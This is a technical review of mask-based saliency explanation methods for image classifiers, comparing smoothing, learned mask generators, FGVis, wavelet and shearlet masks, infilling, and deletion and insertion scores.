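To score a map, Pihlgren and Främling removed pixels in ten steps, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and subtracted the second average probability from the first. A higher difference is better. These are the averages, in percentage points, for the Gaussian blur:

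| Segments and credit | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one value per cell | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid, spread smoothly | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Superpixels, one value each | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Superpixels, spread smoothly | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Spreading the credit helped in every column. The kind of smoothing hardly mattered on the grid, where bilinear interpolation came within 0.3 points of the Gaussian blur. Unlike interpolation, the blur also works on superpixels, which have irregular shapes.

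Pihlgren and Främling conclude that the formula has little impact compared with the other choices. Their averages only partly support this. On the grid, smooth spreading adds 1.6 to 2.1 points, while the best and worst formulas differ by 1.2 or 1.3. On superpixels, spreading adds at most 0.8 points, which is less than the difference between formulas. Superpixels already follow the edges in the picture, so smoothing may have less to correct.

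The sampling rule mattered far more than either. With 4,000 or 8,000 random masks, all four formulas scored between 24.0 and 25.8. With the same number of masks drawn in a fixed order, starting with those that remove almost nothing or almost everything, they scored between 14.7 and 18.8. The formula became important with only 50 random masks, when PDA and RISE's formula scored 16.0 but LIME and SHAP scored 6.8. A linear model with 49 segments and a constant has 50 unknowns, so 50 measurements leave no extra data to average out noise.

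The experiment provides less evidence about smooth masks than its title suggests. It measures the benefit of smoothing the credit afterwards, but every combination used softened masks to edit the picture, so there is no comparison with hard-edged ones. Some of the measured benefit may come from ties, because all the pixels in a cell have the same rank when the credit isn't spread, and the test removes them in an arbitrary order. The experiment also leaves out RISE's random shifts, which only RISE's formula can accommodate.

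### Smoothing the noise in a gradient estimate

GEEX, a method from Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, also relies on random sampling, but its masks are noise added to the picture, with no kept or removed regions. It estimates gradients from outputs alone, at points on the line between a blurred copy and the original, and uses them to imitate Integrated Gradients. If the noise ε has variance σ², the estimated gradient at pixel k is the average of f(x + ε)·ε_k/σ². For small noise this is approximately

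g_k + Σ_{j≠k} ρ_jk·g_j

where g_k is the true gradient and ρ_jk is the correlation between the noise at pixels j and k. Independent noise has ρ_jk = 0, so only the true gradient remains.

On ImageNet, Cai and Wunder first blur the noise with a filter that is 5 pixels wide and has a standard deviation of 0.7. Neighbouring pixels then change together, so a whole local pattern, such as an edge, is more likely to disappear at once and affect the output. But the filter also gives the noise at adjacent pixels a correlation of about 0.58, so if the rest of the calculation stays the same, a pixel that has no effect on the output receives more than half of its neighbour's gradient.

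Cai and Wunder acknowledge that this trades correctness for usefulness, and they recommend it only for high-resolution pictures. Their proof that the credits add up to the difference in output between the picture and its blurred copy no longer applies, because it needs independent noise to make the terms in ρ_jk vanish. RISE blends neighbouring pixels in the same way over a much greater distance, but it has no guarantee about what its values add up to.

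GEEX, which uses light smoothing, scored 0.795 on ImageNet to RISE's 0.766, with 5,000 queries each, in a deletion test with a blurred fill, where higher is better. Integrated Gradients, which uses the true gradients, scored 0.881. The methods differ in too many ways for these scores to show how much smoothing is best.

### Training a network to draw the masks

Random sampling takes thousands of classifier runs per picture, and a mask search takes hundreds. In 2017, Dabkowski and Gal did most of the computation in advance by training a second network to draw the masks. They used a U-Net, which first shrinks a picture to extract its content and then enlarges the result to recover where that content is. After training on 250,000 ImageNet pictures, the network could process more than a hundred pictures a second.

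Dabkowski and Gal's training objective combines the preservation and deletion games with penalties for the mask's size and total variation. They also expected the network to discourage artefacts. A search on a single picture can tailor a pattern to that picture, so they thought it needed a large smoothness penalty, which made the masks blurry. Such patterns would be much harder to produce with one network used for every picture.

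That protection was incomplete. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, trained many such networks and tuned the size and smoothness penalties for each. For a fixed classifier, networks trained only on versions of the deletion game marked objects extremely poorly. Phang and colleagues point out that mask networks can also learn adversarial changes. Training on both games at once gave much better results, as Dabkowski and Gal had also found.

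### A mask as a function of position and area

Byra and Skibbe train a new network for each picture. The network takes as input the two coordinates of a pixel and the desired area of the mask, but not the picture itself, and outputs the mask value at that pixel. Running it on all the coordinates produces the whole mask.

A plain network of this type is slow to learn anything that changes quickly with position, so the method first applies a Fourier encoding. This replaces each input with sines and cosines of several frequencies, for example

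sin(2πkx), cos(2πkx)

where x runs from 0 to 1 across the picture and k is the number of waves that fit into it. With low frequencies the network can easily draw only broad shapes, and higher ones make finer detail available. A wave that fits six times into a 224-pixel picture repeats every 37 pixels. This is not a strict limit, because later layers can combine waves into sharper shapes. Byra and Skibbe use six frequencies and 128 components.

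The encoded inputs pass through five layers of 256 units each, and a final function squeezes the output into the range from 0 to 1. The mask's smoothness comes from the frequencies and from a smoothing filter, modelled on the one in extremal perturbation, that Byra and Skibbe apply to the finished mask. It cannot come from a shortage of parameters, as it does on a coarse grid, because the network has roughly 300,000 weights, about six for every pixel in the mask.

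Training for one picture repeats these steps 4,000 times:

1. Draw an area at random between 2.5% and 20% of the picture.
2. Compute the mask for that area at every pixel and smooth it.
3. Blur the picture where the mask removes it, and read off the classifier's probability for the class.
4. Change the network's weights to raise the probability and to lower Fong and colleagues' area loss.

This takes about three minutes on one high-end graphics card. Afterwards, the network can produce a mask of any area in the range almost immediately. Byra and Skibbe compute masks with areas of 2.5, 5, 10 and 20% and select the smallest one that reaches a probability threshold.

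The main advantage of the coordinate network is consistency between areas. Extremal perturbation searches for a mask separately at each area, so it may mark a dog's face at 5% and its back at 10%. The coordinate network takes area as an input, along with position, so a small change in area normally produces a small change in the mask. Byra and Skibbe show masks that grow steadily as the area increases, and report that the actual areas also follow the requested ones more closely. Their evidence for both is a set of example pictures.

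Steady growth makes a series of masks easier to read, but it comes from the coordinate network and may not reflect the classifier. Suppose the best 5% region is a bird's head and the best 10% region is a second bird. Separate searches can find each region. The coordinate network uses the same weights for both mask sizes, which favours masks that change gradually, so it may produce a worse region at one of the sizes. Smooth growth is therefore only weak evidence that the regions the classifier relies on are nested. Continuity also does not guarantee that the smaller mask lies inside the larger one.

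### Recent generators that still use total variation

Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, train a small U-Net to produce masks for a fixed ResNet-18. Their loss adds up seven terms:

- The classifier's internal activations on the masked picture should match those on the original.
- The probabilities of all classes should match too.
- The predicted label should stay the same.
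- The mask should be small.
- Its values should be close to 0 or 1. The penalty is |m − m²|, which is zero at both ends and largest at 0.5.
- Its total variation, with an exponent of 1, should be low.
- The label should survive when random noise replaces the removed pixels.

The combination produces compact regions with sharp edges, because total variation with this exponent allows sharp edges and the fifth term removes soft ones. One mask for a dog kept about 5% of the picture, and one for an otter kept about 2%.

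The same researchers extended the method to other classifiers, including a vision transformer. In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) train the U-Net from scratch for each picture, which takes seconds. They report that the size penalty alone often leaves scattered speckles, and that penalizing total variation is necessary to get masks without noise. This fits Dabkowski and Gal's reasoning, since a network trained on one picture can fit its patterns to that picture.

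The evidence for the smoothness term is a set of example masks made with different weights, with no measurements. The weights also vary from picture to picture. In the printed examples, the total variation weight ranges from 2.7 for a jackfruit to 57 for a basketball, so two masks may differ in size or compactness because of their weights.

The classifier often gives the masked pictures a higher probability than the originals. The dog's probability rose from 0.26 to 0.53, and the jackfruit's from 0.62 to 0.92. Suhail and colleagues attribute the dog's increase to the removal of irrelevant background, which is plausible. But a sharp-edged region on a blank background also introduces a new outline, and the examples don't separate the two effects. The noise term makes it harder to rely on one particular background, but the outline remains whatever background is used.

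In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) train the mask generator and the classifier together. The generator is a U-Net, and the classifier is a ResNet-18 that learns to label both the original picture and a masked copy. Noise with the same average and spread as the picture fills the removed parts. The loss has five equally weighted terms: two for the labels of the two versions, one that keeps the classifier's internal representations of them similar, one for the distribution of mask values, and a total variation penalty with squared differences.

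The term for mask values sets a target distribution with most values near 0 or 1 and an average of about 0.29, but the masks for ImageNet averaged about 0.5, so they were far from minimal. On ultrasound scans, the mask values over the black background matched much of the target distribution, so the term did little to make the mask selective in the rest of the image.

Formby and colleagues measured what each term contributes on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes:

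| Training loss | Accuracy, original picture | Accuracy, masked picture | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five terms | 73.81% | 67.19% | 61.06 |
| Without smoothness | 74.60% | 67.33% | 58.88 |
| Without matching descriptions | 72.98% | 65.26% | 59.16 |
| Without the target for mask values | 74.92% | 74.92% | 27.35 |

Removing the smoothness term lowered the insertion score by 2.2 points, or just under 4%, compared with the 9% drop that Qi and colleagues found for I-GOS on a coarse grid. The term also seems to reduce accuracy slightly. According to the 2026 paper, smoothness improves predictive performance, but both accuracies in its own results were slightly higher without the term.

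Even the insertion scores are hard to interpret, because each row describes a different classifier. Removing a term changes how both the classifier and the generator are trained, so a lower score could mean a worse mask or a classifier that needs more of the image. Training generators with and without the smoothness term for the same fixed classifier would be a cleaner test.

### One opaque network explaining another

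Byra and Skibbe acknowledge that their method may deserve less trust than other techniques, because it explains a network that nobody understands by training another that nobody understands either.

The objection is weaker than it sounds for a single mask, because running the classifier on the edited picture tests the mask in the same way whether it came from a neural network, a grid search or a person drawing by hand. The coordinate network's weights only describe a mask for one picture, much like the 1,024 grid parameters in TorchRay.

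But the check doesn't show why the generator produced this region rather than another that would also have passed, and Byra and Skibbe sometimes got a different region when they started from different random weights. It also can't detect a region that is larger than necessary, since extra pixels rarely make a preservation mask fail. This matters most for generators trained on many pictures, which can learn what usually appears in a picture. In early training runs, Dabkowski and Gal's network always marked the dominant object, regardless of the class it was supposed to explain. They corrected this by requesting a false class 30% of the time and rewarding an empty mask in those cases. They also acknowledge that their network may have biases.

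A more serious problem is that training a mask generator against changing classifiers can make its masks smoother and more convincing but less informative about the network being explained. Phang and colleagues compared generators trained for a fixed classifier with generators trained against a set of classifiers that kept learning from masked pictures. The second approach generally gave more connected masks and, with both games combined, reduced the error in locating objects from 35.7% to 33.4%. But Phang and colleagues warn that such a mask shows what any classifier might use, and may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one.

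Joint training appears to avoid this problem, because the classifier that the mask explains is the one that makes the prediction. Formby and colleagues argue that the visible region must be sufficient, since the classifier's masked prediction uses nothing else. However, the generator processes the whole picture before producing the mask, and the classifier trains on its masks. The two could learn to use the mask's outline as a code for the class, with one shape for birds and another for boats. The prediction would then depend partly on pixels that the mask was supposed to remove, the same weakness that affected the retraining experiment by Carter and colleagues. A smoothness penalty limits the shapes available for such a code, but a few smooth shapes are enough to distinguish many classes.

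## Keeping fine detail without a smooth mask

Every smooth mask has to treat neighbouring pixels almost alike, whether the smoothness comes from a penalty, a coarse grid or a neural network. This makes it hard to separate the evidence from something irrelevant right next to it. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a child playing a harp, where a smooth mask does not separate the harp from the child. A viewer therefore cannot tell from the mask whether the network needs a player in the image to recognise a harp.

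A wire fence is harder still because TorchRay's default kernel cannot cleanly remove a narrow strip between two kept regions. If two wires are 20 pixels apart, a blurred fill softens the background midway between them by at most about 8 pixels, so large shapes behind the fence stay visible. Wagner and colleagues, who give every pixel its own mask value, produced a mask for "fence" that contains mainly fence pixels. In a similar picture, their mask left out a blue sign on a chain-link fence.

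Small lesions matter in practice. Wagner and colleagues used their method, FGVis, to explain a network that detects diabetic eye disease. They checked whether the marked pixels revealed each type of lesion in 89 photographs of the retina, on which four experts had outlined the lesions. The table compares FGVis with a coarse activation heat map that Gondal and colleagues used in 2017. For each lesion type, it shows the percentage of images containing that type in which each method found it. To count as found, a lesion had to have a 50% overlap with the experts' outlines.

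| Lesion | Coarse heat map | FGVis |
|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages | 97.2 | 90.5 |
| Hard exudates (fatty deposits) | 93.3 | 81.6 |
| Soft exudates (pale, fluffy patches) | 81.8 | 80.0 |
| Small red dots | 50 | 86.0 |

Fine detail helped only with the small red dots, which cover a few pixels each. But FGVis leads on all four types if it needs only a 25% overlap, a threshold Wagner and colleagues prefer because the experts' outlines are coarse. FGVis was compared with a heat map, not a smooth perturbation mask, so this is only indirect evidence against smooth masks.

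### Blocking features that the original lacks

A method that gives up smoothness needs another defence against artefacts. Trędowicz and colleagues use random shifts and mixed fills so that artefacts don't work reliably. FGVis, from 2019, is designed to prevent the search from producing them.

Its premise is that each neuron in an image classifier responds to some feature, such as an edge or part of an object, at a particular place in the picture. An honest edit can only remove features, so no neuron should respond more strongly to the edited picture e than it did to the original x. If h is the neuron's output, or activation, the rule is

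0 ≤ h(e) ≤ h(x) if h(x) is positive or zero

h(x) ≤ h(e) ≤ 0 if h(x) is negative

The rule applies after every nonlinear layer except the final classification layer. Wagner and colleagues enforce it by changing only the gradients that guide the search. At each neuron, the gradient of the class output passes through unchanged if the activation lies within its bounds, and becomes zero otherwise. They decided against a penalty for violations, which would add another weight to tune, and against extra layers that clip the activations, which would change the network being explained.

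Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on the original picture. If its activation on the edited picture is 1.5, its gradient passes to the search, but if it is 2.3, the gradient is blocked for that step. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero or a positive number and pass no gradient at zero. In these networks, a neuron that was inactive on the original picture never passes a gradient to the search.

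The rule guides the search but does not strictly enforce the bounds. A neuron can still exceed its limit as a side effect of changes driven by other neurons' gradients, and its own blocked gradient will not push it back within the limit. But the network's forward computation is unchanged, so anyone can test the result by running the original classifier on the edited picture.

The defence has no settings to tune, but the full method has a size penalty λ, which it chooses automatically by trying up to 13 values between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹⁰. In the deletion game, it stops at the first value that changes the label. Each search takes 500 steps.

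FGVis also masks red, green and blue separately, which can reveal a dependence on colour that a mask with one value per pixel would hide. For VGG16, the preservation masks for school buses consistently kept the yellow, while those for minivans kept mostly edges. When Wagner and colleagues checked this by swapping the colour channels of the photographs, only 8.3% of the 42 correctly classified school buses kept their label on average, compared with 83.3% of the 21 minivans.

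### Asking for a class that is absent

If a search can produce convincing evidence for something that is not in the picture, its evidence for what is there deserves little trust. Wagner and colleagues tested for this with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each of which the network assigned to its true class with a probability of at least 99.5%. For each photograph, they searched for an explanation of the class that the network considered least likely. The search began with a plain fill and had no size penalty, which made it as easy as possible to create evidence for the absent class.

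A second version of the test used a completely black picture and targeted each of 998 classes in turn. The mask could only blend black with the average colour, so any class it produced had to be an artefact.

| Network | Undefended, both tests | Defended, photographs | Defended, black picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 100% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| ResNet50 | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
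| GoogLeNet | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The undefended search succeeded every time. The defended search's two successes on photographs had low confidence, and Wagner and colleagues suspect those pictures contained some real evidence for the class. For the lizard picture that had yielded a "limousine", the defended search returned a blank picture when the target class was limousine and a recognisable animal when it was lizard.

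This is strong evidence that the defence prevents a search from creating features, but much weaker evidence about cancelling existing ones, which the rule explicitly allows. A faint pattern that weakens the network's response to a cat's fur could satisfy every bound and still leave the cat in plain view. Wagner and colleagues prefer the deletion game, which works by weakening features, but the absent-class test checks only whether a class can be created from a plain fill. Their deletion masks mostly follow the object's edges, and FGVis has good deletion scores, so the masks are unlikely to consist only of such patterns.

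Fine masks also show structure that is hard to interpret. On ResNet50, FGVis produced a grid pattern across the object and, more faintly, outside it. Earlier researchers had linked such patterns to the network's skip connections, which carry information past some layers. A smooth mask would average the grid away, making the picture clearer but hiding a possible sign of how the architecture processes pixels.

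The defence requires access to the network's interior, because the search uses the activations at every nonlinear layer and alters the gradients there. Unlike RISE, it therefore cannot explain a classifier that returns only its outputs.

*HyenaPixel* (Spravil, Houben and Behnke, 2024) later applied FGVis to newer architectures, including networks with attention layers, the main component of transformers. On a photograph of a dog, their masks were smoother and denser than those for VGG and ResNet. All the newer networks depended somewhat on the background, and those with attention also responded to uninformative areas such as the roof of a house. Spravil and colleagues think this is probably related to how transformers store general information in such patches.

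A single dog image is weak evidence that the defence works on these networks, and the paper reports no absent-class test for them. It describes bounds only on activation layers, which would leave the attention weights free to change. Every mask value also had to be raised to the seventh power to make the masks more visible, which turns 0.9 into 0.48. Many pixels had therefore probably lost only a little of their original content, as one would expect if the masks relied partly on faint cancelling patterns.

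### Masking patterns instead of pixels

A mask that sets each pixel independently can separate a wire from the background beside it, but not two patterns that share the same pixels, such as a fine texture and the broad shading beneath it. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) avoids this limit by masking the patterns instead of the pixels.

Their method, CartoonX, first applies a wavelet transform, which rewrites the picture as a coarse copy plus a sum of wavelets. A wavelet is a small ripple with a particular position, size and orientation, and its coefficient is the amount of that ripple in the picture. The reverse transform recovers the picture exactly.

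Suppose four pixels in a row have brightness 110, 90, 70 and 50. The row combines a broad step from light to dark with fine stripes. Haar wavelets, the simplest kind, break it down as follows:

| Part | Coefficient | Contribution to the row |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 80 | 80, 80, 80, 80 |
| Broad step | 20 | 20, 20, −20, −20 |
| Left stripe | 10 | 10, −10, 0, 0 |
| Right stripe | 10 | 0, 0, 10, −10 |

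Removing the broad step leaves the stripes on an even background, with values 90, 70, 90, 70. A pixel mask with a fill of 80 cannot produce this row, however jagged the mask is. The second pixel would have to be 70, but blending its original value of 90 with the fill of 80 only gives values between 80 and 90.

CartoonX looks for a small set of coefficients that preserves the network's output. If h now stands for the wavelet coefficients, v for random replacements and W⁻¹ for the reverse transform, the edited picture and the objective are

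e = W⁻¹(m·h + (1 − m)·v)

minimise E[d(f(x), f(e))] + λ·Σ m

The distance d measures how much the output changes, for example as the squared change in the predicted class's probability. The replacements at each scale have the same average and spread as the picture's own coefficients at that scale. The search starts by keeping everything and takes 2,000 steps, with 64 random draws at each step. Kolek and colleagues used smoother wavelets than Haar because Haar wavelets made the explanations look like large square blocks.

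The λ penalty favours pictures made of smooth areas with a few sharp boundaries, because a large smooth area needs only a few coarse coefficients, while sharp detail needs many fine ones. Sharp detail should therefore remain only where it helps preserve the classifier's output. In a photograph of a sports car, CartoonX kept the car sharp and blurred an SUV and some dogs.

To display the result, CartoonX multiplies the mask by the wavelet coefficients of a greyscale copy and converts the product back into a picture. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) explains that this step is necessary because the mask is defined over wavelet coefficients rather than pixels. Unlike in a heat map, brightness in the displayed picture does not indicate importance.

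Kolek and colleagues describe the displayed picture as sufficient to retain the classification. However, the search tested a colour picture with noise in place of the removed coefficients, while the displayed picture is grey and has zeros there. The choice between noise and zeros matters, because using zeros during the search gave much less meaningful explanations. Running the classifier on the displayed picture would test whether it is sufficient.

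The most striking examples are images that the network misclassified. MobileNetV3-Small, a compact network for phones, labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the CartoonX picture the dog looks like a baby. In another example, a man's striped sweater labelled "screw" looks like the thread of a screw. These readings are plausible, but the people making them already know the wrong label and are looking for it. Kolek and colleagues also show explanations that they could not interpret, and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the method failed or the network based its decision on something that makes no sense to people.

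### Shearlets and the penalty on brightness

A blurry area in a CartoonX picture is ambiguous. It may be evidence, or it may remain because keeping it adds little to the penalty. ShearletX, the method that separated the harp from the child, deals with this by also penalising the brightness left in the explanation. Its objective is

maximise E[f_c(S⁻¹(m·s + (1 − m)·u))] − λ₁·Σ m − λ₂·‖S⁻¹(m·s)‖₁

Here s stands for the picture's shearlet coefficients, u for random replacements and S⁻¹ for the reverse transform. The λ₁ term penalises the number of coefficients kept, and the λ₂ term penalises the sum of the absolute pixel values in the resulting explanation. An even area now remains only if keeping it raises the class probability enough. ShearletX kept the brown of a foxhound's head and the green of a frog, but it can distort colours the network does not need.

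The new penalty has its own bias. If black has the value 0, as it does in CartoonX, keeping a white object adds more to the penalty than keeping an equally informative black one, even though an object's brightness doesn't show how much the network relies on it.

Shearlets are elongated, tilted relatives of wavelets. A shearlet of scale a has a width proportional to a and a length proportional to √a, so finer shearlets are longer relative to their width. At a scale of 1/64, a shearlet is 1/64 wide and 1/8 long. About 8 of these shearlets, with the right tilt, can cover a straight edge of length 1, which would cross about 64 square wavelets of the same width. Because shearlets can represent an edge with fewer coefficients, a penalty on the number of coefficients leaves edges crisper than it would with wavelets. WaveletX, a version of the method that keeps the brightness penalty but uses ordinary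 wavelets, produces less crisp edges.

Shearlets overlap heavily, so representing a picture takes many more shearlets than wavelets. A 256 by 256 picture has 65,536 wavelet coefficients per colour, but the implementation of ShearletX uses 49 times as many shearlet coefficients. With one mask for all three colours, the search sets about 3.2 million values, compared with 1,024 for TorchRay's default grid. Searching over so many values would be a serious risk if the search could create new structure.

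### Why masking cannot create an edge

Kolek and colleagues define artefacts as edges that appear in the explanation but not in the original picture. They prove that masking shearlet coefficients cannot create such edges in a continuous picture, which has a brightness at every point instead of pixels.

The theorem uses the wavefront set, a list of all the places where a picture is not smooth, together with the direction of each irregularity. For a picture made of smooth areas with sharp borders, these are the borders and their orientations. If x̂ is the picture after masking and WF is the wavefront set, the theorem states that

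WF(x̂) ⊂ WF(x)

Every edge in the masked picture is therefore also an edge in the original, at the same place and in the same direction.

The proof depends on how coefficients behave as shearlets become finer. At an edge, shearlets aligned with it keep relatively large coefficients. Where the picture is smooth, the coefficients shrink faster than any power of the scale a:

|s(a)| ≤ C_N·a^N for every N, once a is small enough

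A mask multiplies each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, so the masked coefficients are never larger in magnitude than the originals and shrink at least as fast at finer scales. The masked picture is therefore smooth wherever the original was. Masking can weaken or remove an edge, but it cannot create one, because a new edge would need coefficients that shrink more slowly than the originals.

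The printed proof has a gap because it assumes that transforming the masked picture again gives exactly the masked coefficients. This does not generally hold for shearlets, because they overlap and many sets of coefficients can produce the same picture. The corresponding theorem about WaveletX avoids the problem because its wavelets form an orthonormal basis, meaning that they do not duplicate one another's information. The conclusion for shearlets may well still be true, since a shearlet overlaps mainly with others of similar position, scale and direction.

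The theorem also applies only to the displayed explanation. During the search, the classifier's input also includes noise in the removed coefficients, and that noise can contain edges, although it changes at every step.

A bigger limit is that digital pictures have no detail smaller than a pixel. The theorem rules out new jumps, but masking can still make a gentle slope much steeper. A brightness change that takes place within three pixels may be mathematically smooth and still count as an edge for a person, a network or an edge detector. Kolek and colleagues argue that digital pictures approximate continuous ones better as resolution rises, and they tested how well the result holds at ordinary resolutions.

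### Scores for false edges and concise evidence

The check required a measure of false edges. Kolek and colleagues run an edge detector on the original and on the explanation, and calculate

hallucination score = edge pixels found only in the explanation / edge pixels in the original

If the original has 2,000 edge pixels and the explanation has 500, of which 40 are new, the score is 40/2,000 = 0.02. Scores of about this size correspond to very few visible false edges. But an entirely black explanation has a perfect score of 0, so the measure needs a companion that rewards keeping the evidence. This is the conciseness-preciseness score:

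CP = retained class probability / retained image information

Both quantities are fractions of their values for the original picture. Kolek and colleagues measure information in three ways. The first adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, and the second adds up those of the pixels. The third uses entropy to calculate how many coefficients the picture's energy is effectively spread over, so energy spread evenly over four coefficients counts as 4.

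An explanation that keeps 90% of the probability and 15% of the information has a CP score of 6. One that keeps only 30% of the probability and 4% of the information scores higher, at 7.5. A high CP score is therefore informative only alongside the percentage of probability kept.

Kolek and colleagues calculated the scores on 500 random ImageNet validation images, with ResNet18 as the classifier. They compared ShearletX and WaveletX with TorchRay's smooth masks at 20% area and with free pixel masks, which have no smoothness restriction. Smooth masks had almost no false edges, while free masks had an extremely large number. ShearletX and WaveletX had moderately more than smooth masks on average, but their worst cases were far better than those of free masks.

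ShearletX had a higher average CP score than both smooth masks and WaveletX on all three measures of information, and a slightly lower hallucination score than WaveletX. Its advantage over smooth masks remained at areas of 5% and 10%, and when MobileNetV3-Small replaced ResNet18. These results support the claim that shearlet masks can discard content that smooth masks have to keep, such as the child behind a harp.

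The size of the advantage means less, because the same researchers designed the method and both scores. ShearletX directly penalises the sum of the absolute pixel values, which is also one of the three measures of information, whereas smooth masks had to fill a fixed area even if the network didn't need all of it. The edge detector is also based on shearlets, though Kolek and colleagues chose it because it found edges more reliably than a standard detector.

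Free pixel masks had the highest entropy-based CP score, so a high score can come from artefacts as easily as from real evidence. Excluding artefacts therefore depends on the hallucination score, which detects only those made of new edges. A mask can also create misleading shapes by keeping only some of the real edges. For example, a heavily textured picture contains short lines in many directions, and a mask can keep a subset that forms the outline of something that isn't in the picture.

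This possibility makes one of the paper's most impressive examples harder to interpret. MobileNetV3-Small mistook some clothes hangers for a crab, and a crab is visible in the picture ShearletX produced. The network may have responded to that shape in the full photograph, or the search may have assembled the crab from edges that did not have that effect when the rest of the photograph was present. All the edges would be real either way, so neither the theorem nor the hallucination score can distinguish these cases. An absent-class test would help, but the paper does not report one.

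ShearletX is also slow. It took 54.26 seconds to explain one decision by MobileNetV3-Small, compared with 11.61 seconds for a smooth mask and 7.99 for WaveletX. It is slower because its mask is larger and its transform is more complicated.

### Realistic fills

A method can leave the mask unrestricted and instead make the fill so realistic that masking leaves no strange borders or textures to exploit. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) does this with an infilling network, trained on many photographs to complete pictures with missing parts. If the mask removes a duck from a pond, the network fills the hole with plausible water.

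An infilling network requires each pixel to be marked as either missing or present, so pixels can't be half-removed. FIDO therefore gives each pixel a probability of being kept. At every step it draws masks of zeros and ones from these probabilities, fills the gaps and runs the classifier. It then adjusts the probabilities using an approximate gradient. The final probabilities form the map, which takes about a minute to compute.

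Chang and colleagues saw fewer artefacts with realistic fills than with blur, noise or the average colour. In 1,971 pictures, they also measured the proportion of each map that fell outside the box around the labelled object, and it was lowest with their strongest infilling network. This is an imperfect measure of artefacts, because the classifier may use the object's surroundings.

They preferred the preservation game because deletion produced more artefacts, especially when the fill was the average colour. They argue that a search can lower one class's score by raising any of the 999 others, whereas raising a particular class's score is harder. Fong and Vedaldi had found the opposite in 2017, so the better game seems to depend on the fill and the search method.

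FIDO also relies on smoothness, using a total variation penalty and a 56 by 56 grid of values enlarged to 224 by 224. Each cell is 4 pixels wide, compared with 8 in the 2017 method, so the mask can show more detail, but it is still too coarse for a thin wire.

The main objection to realistic fills is that they can restore the evidence the mask removed. Suppose a mask removes a bird's beak and the infilling network paints a new one based on the visible head. The class score hardly changes, so the beak appears unimportant even if the classifier relies on it. Kolek and colleagues avoided infilling in both CartoonX and ShearletX for this reason. They preferred an unnatural fill whose effects they understood to a realistic one that would let a second network's learned biases influence the explanation.

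Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, call such missed evidence a false negative and propose knockoffs as a statistical remedy. A knockoff is a substitute for the original pixels, made without using the label, that follows the same overall patterns as the data but resembles the original as little as possible. Using knockoffs should therefore keep the picture realistic without restoring the feature that the mask removed.

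Popescu and colleagues tested this on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which are considerably easier than photographs would be. Even so, the quality of the knockoffs depended on the network that generated them, and a version with a larger internal code overfitted. Many knockoffs also looked like a typical example of the same digit, which could restore the evidence as an ordinary infilling network does.

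### Limits on perceptual distance

In 2021, Elliott, Law and Russell, in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, dispensed with the mask and the fill. They search for a small change to the picture that alters its label, much as an attacker would, but they also limit how far the network's internal activations can move. If x′ is the changed picture and C_l(x) stands for the activations at layer l, they minimise

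(M(x′) − T)² + λ′·Σ_l ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖² + λ·‖x′ − x‖²

M is the original class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative once the label has changed. The target T is −2 in most of their experiments. The middle term is the perceptual distance, and the last term keeps the pixel changes small.

Ordinary adversarial examples can rely on tiny changes that grow from layer to layer. The perceptual term penalizes this growth. Unlike the FGVis rule, it discourages activations from falling as well as rising, so it also discourages the cancelling patterns that FGVis permits. In one example, the changes became more concentrated on the object as Elliott and colleagues applied the term to more layers.

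In their insertion and deletion tests on VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16, adding the perceptual term improved both scores for unblurred maps. The insertion score rose from 0.42 to 0.54, and the deletion score fell from 0.10 to 0.07.

But the change to the picture is still invisible to people. It shows where the network is sensitive, but not whether a region would be enough on its own or whether removing it would destroy the prediction. Elliott and colleagues turn the change into a map by averaging its square over the three colour channels at each pixel, and they usually blur the result. A blur 5 pixels wide raised the insertion score further, from 0.54 to 0.63, but worsened the deletion score from 0.07 to 0.12.

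## Testing faithfulness when the mask is smooth

Many masks, like the blurred maps of Elliott and colleagues, score better on insertion and worse on deletion as they become smoother. Smoothness alone can therefore determine which mask ranks higher when a comparison uses only one of the two scores.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both scores in 2018 as tests that don't depend on where people think the object is.

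### The two procedures

The deletion score takes five steps:

1. Rank all the pixels from most to least important.
2. Run the classifier on the original picture and record the class probability.
3. Replace the next few pixels in the ranking with a constant colour and record the probability again.
4. Repeat until no original pixels are left.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

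The insertion score starts from a blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early. Suppose a test with five steps gives these probabilities:

| Share removed or restored | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Insertion | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

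The trapezoidal rule, which joins the points with straight lines, counts the first and last values at half weight:

deletion = 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0) = 0.26

insertion = 0.2 × (0 + 0.40 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.45) = 0.64

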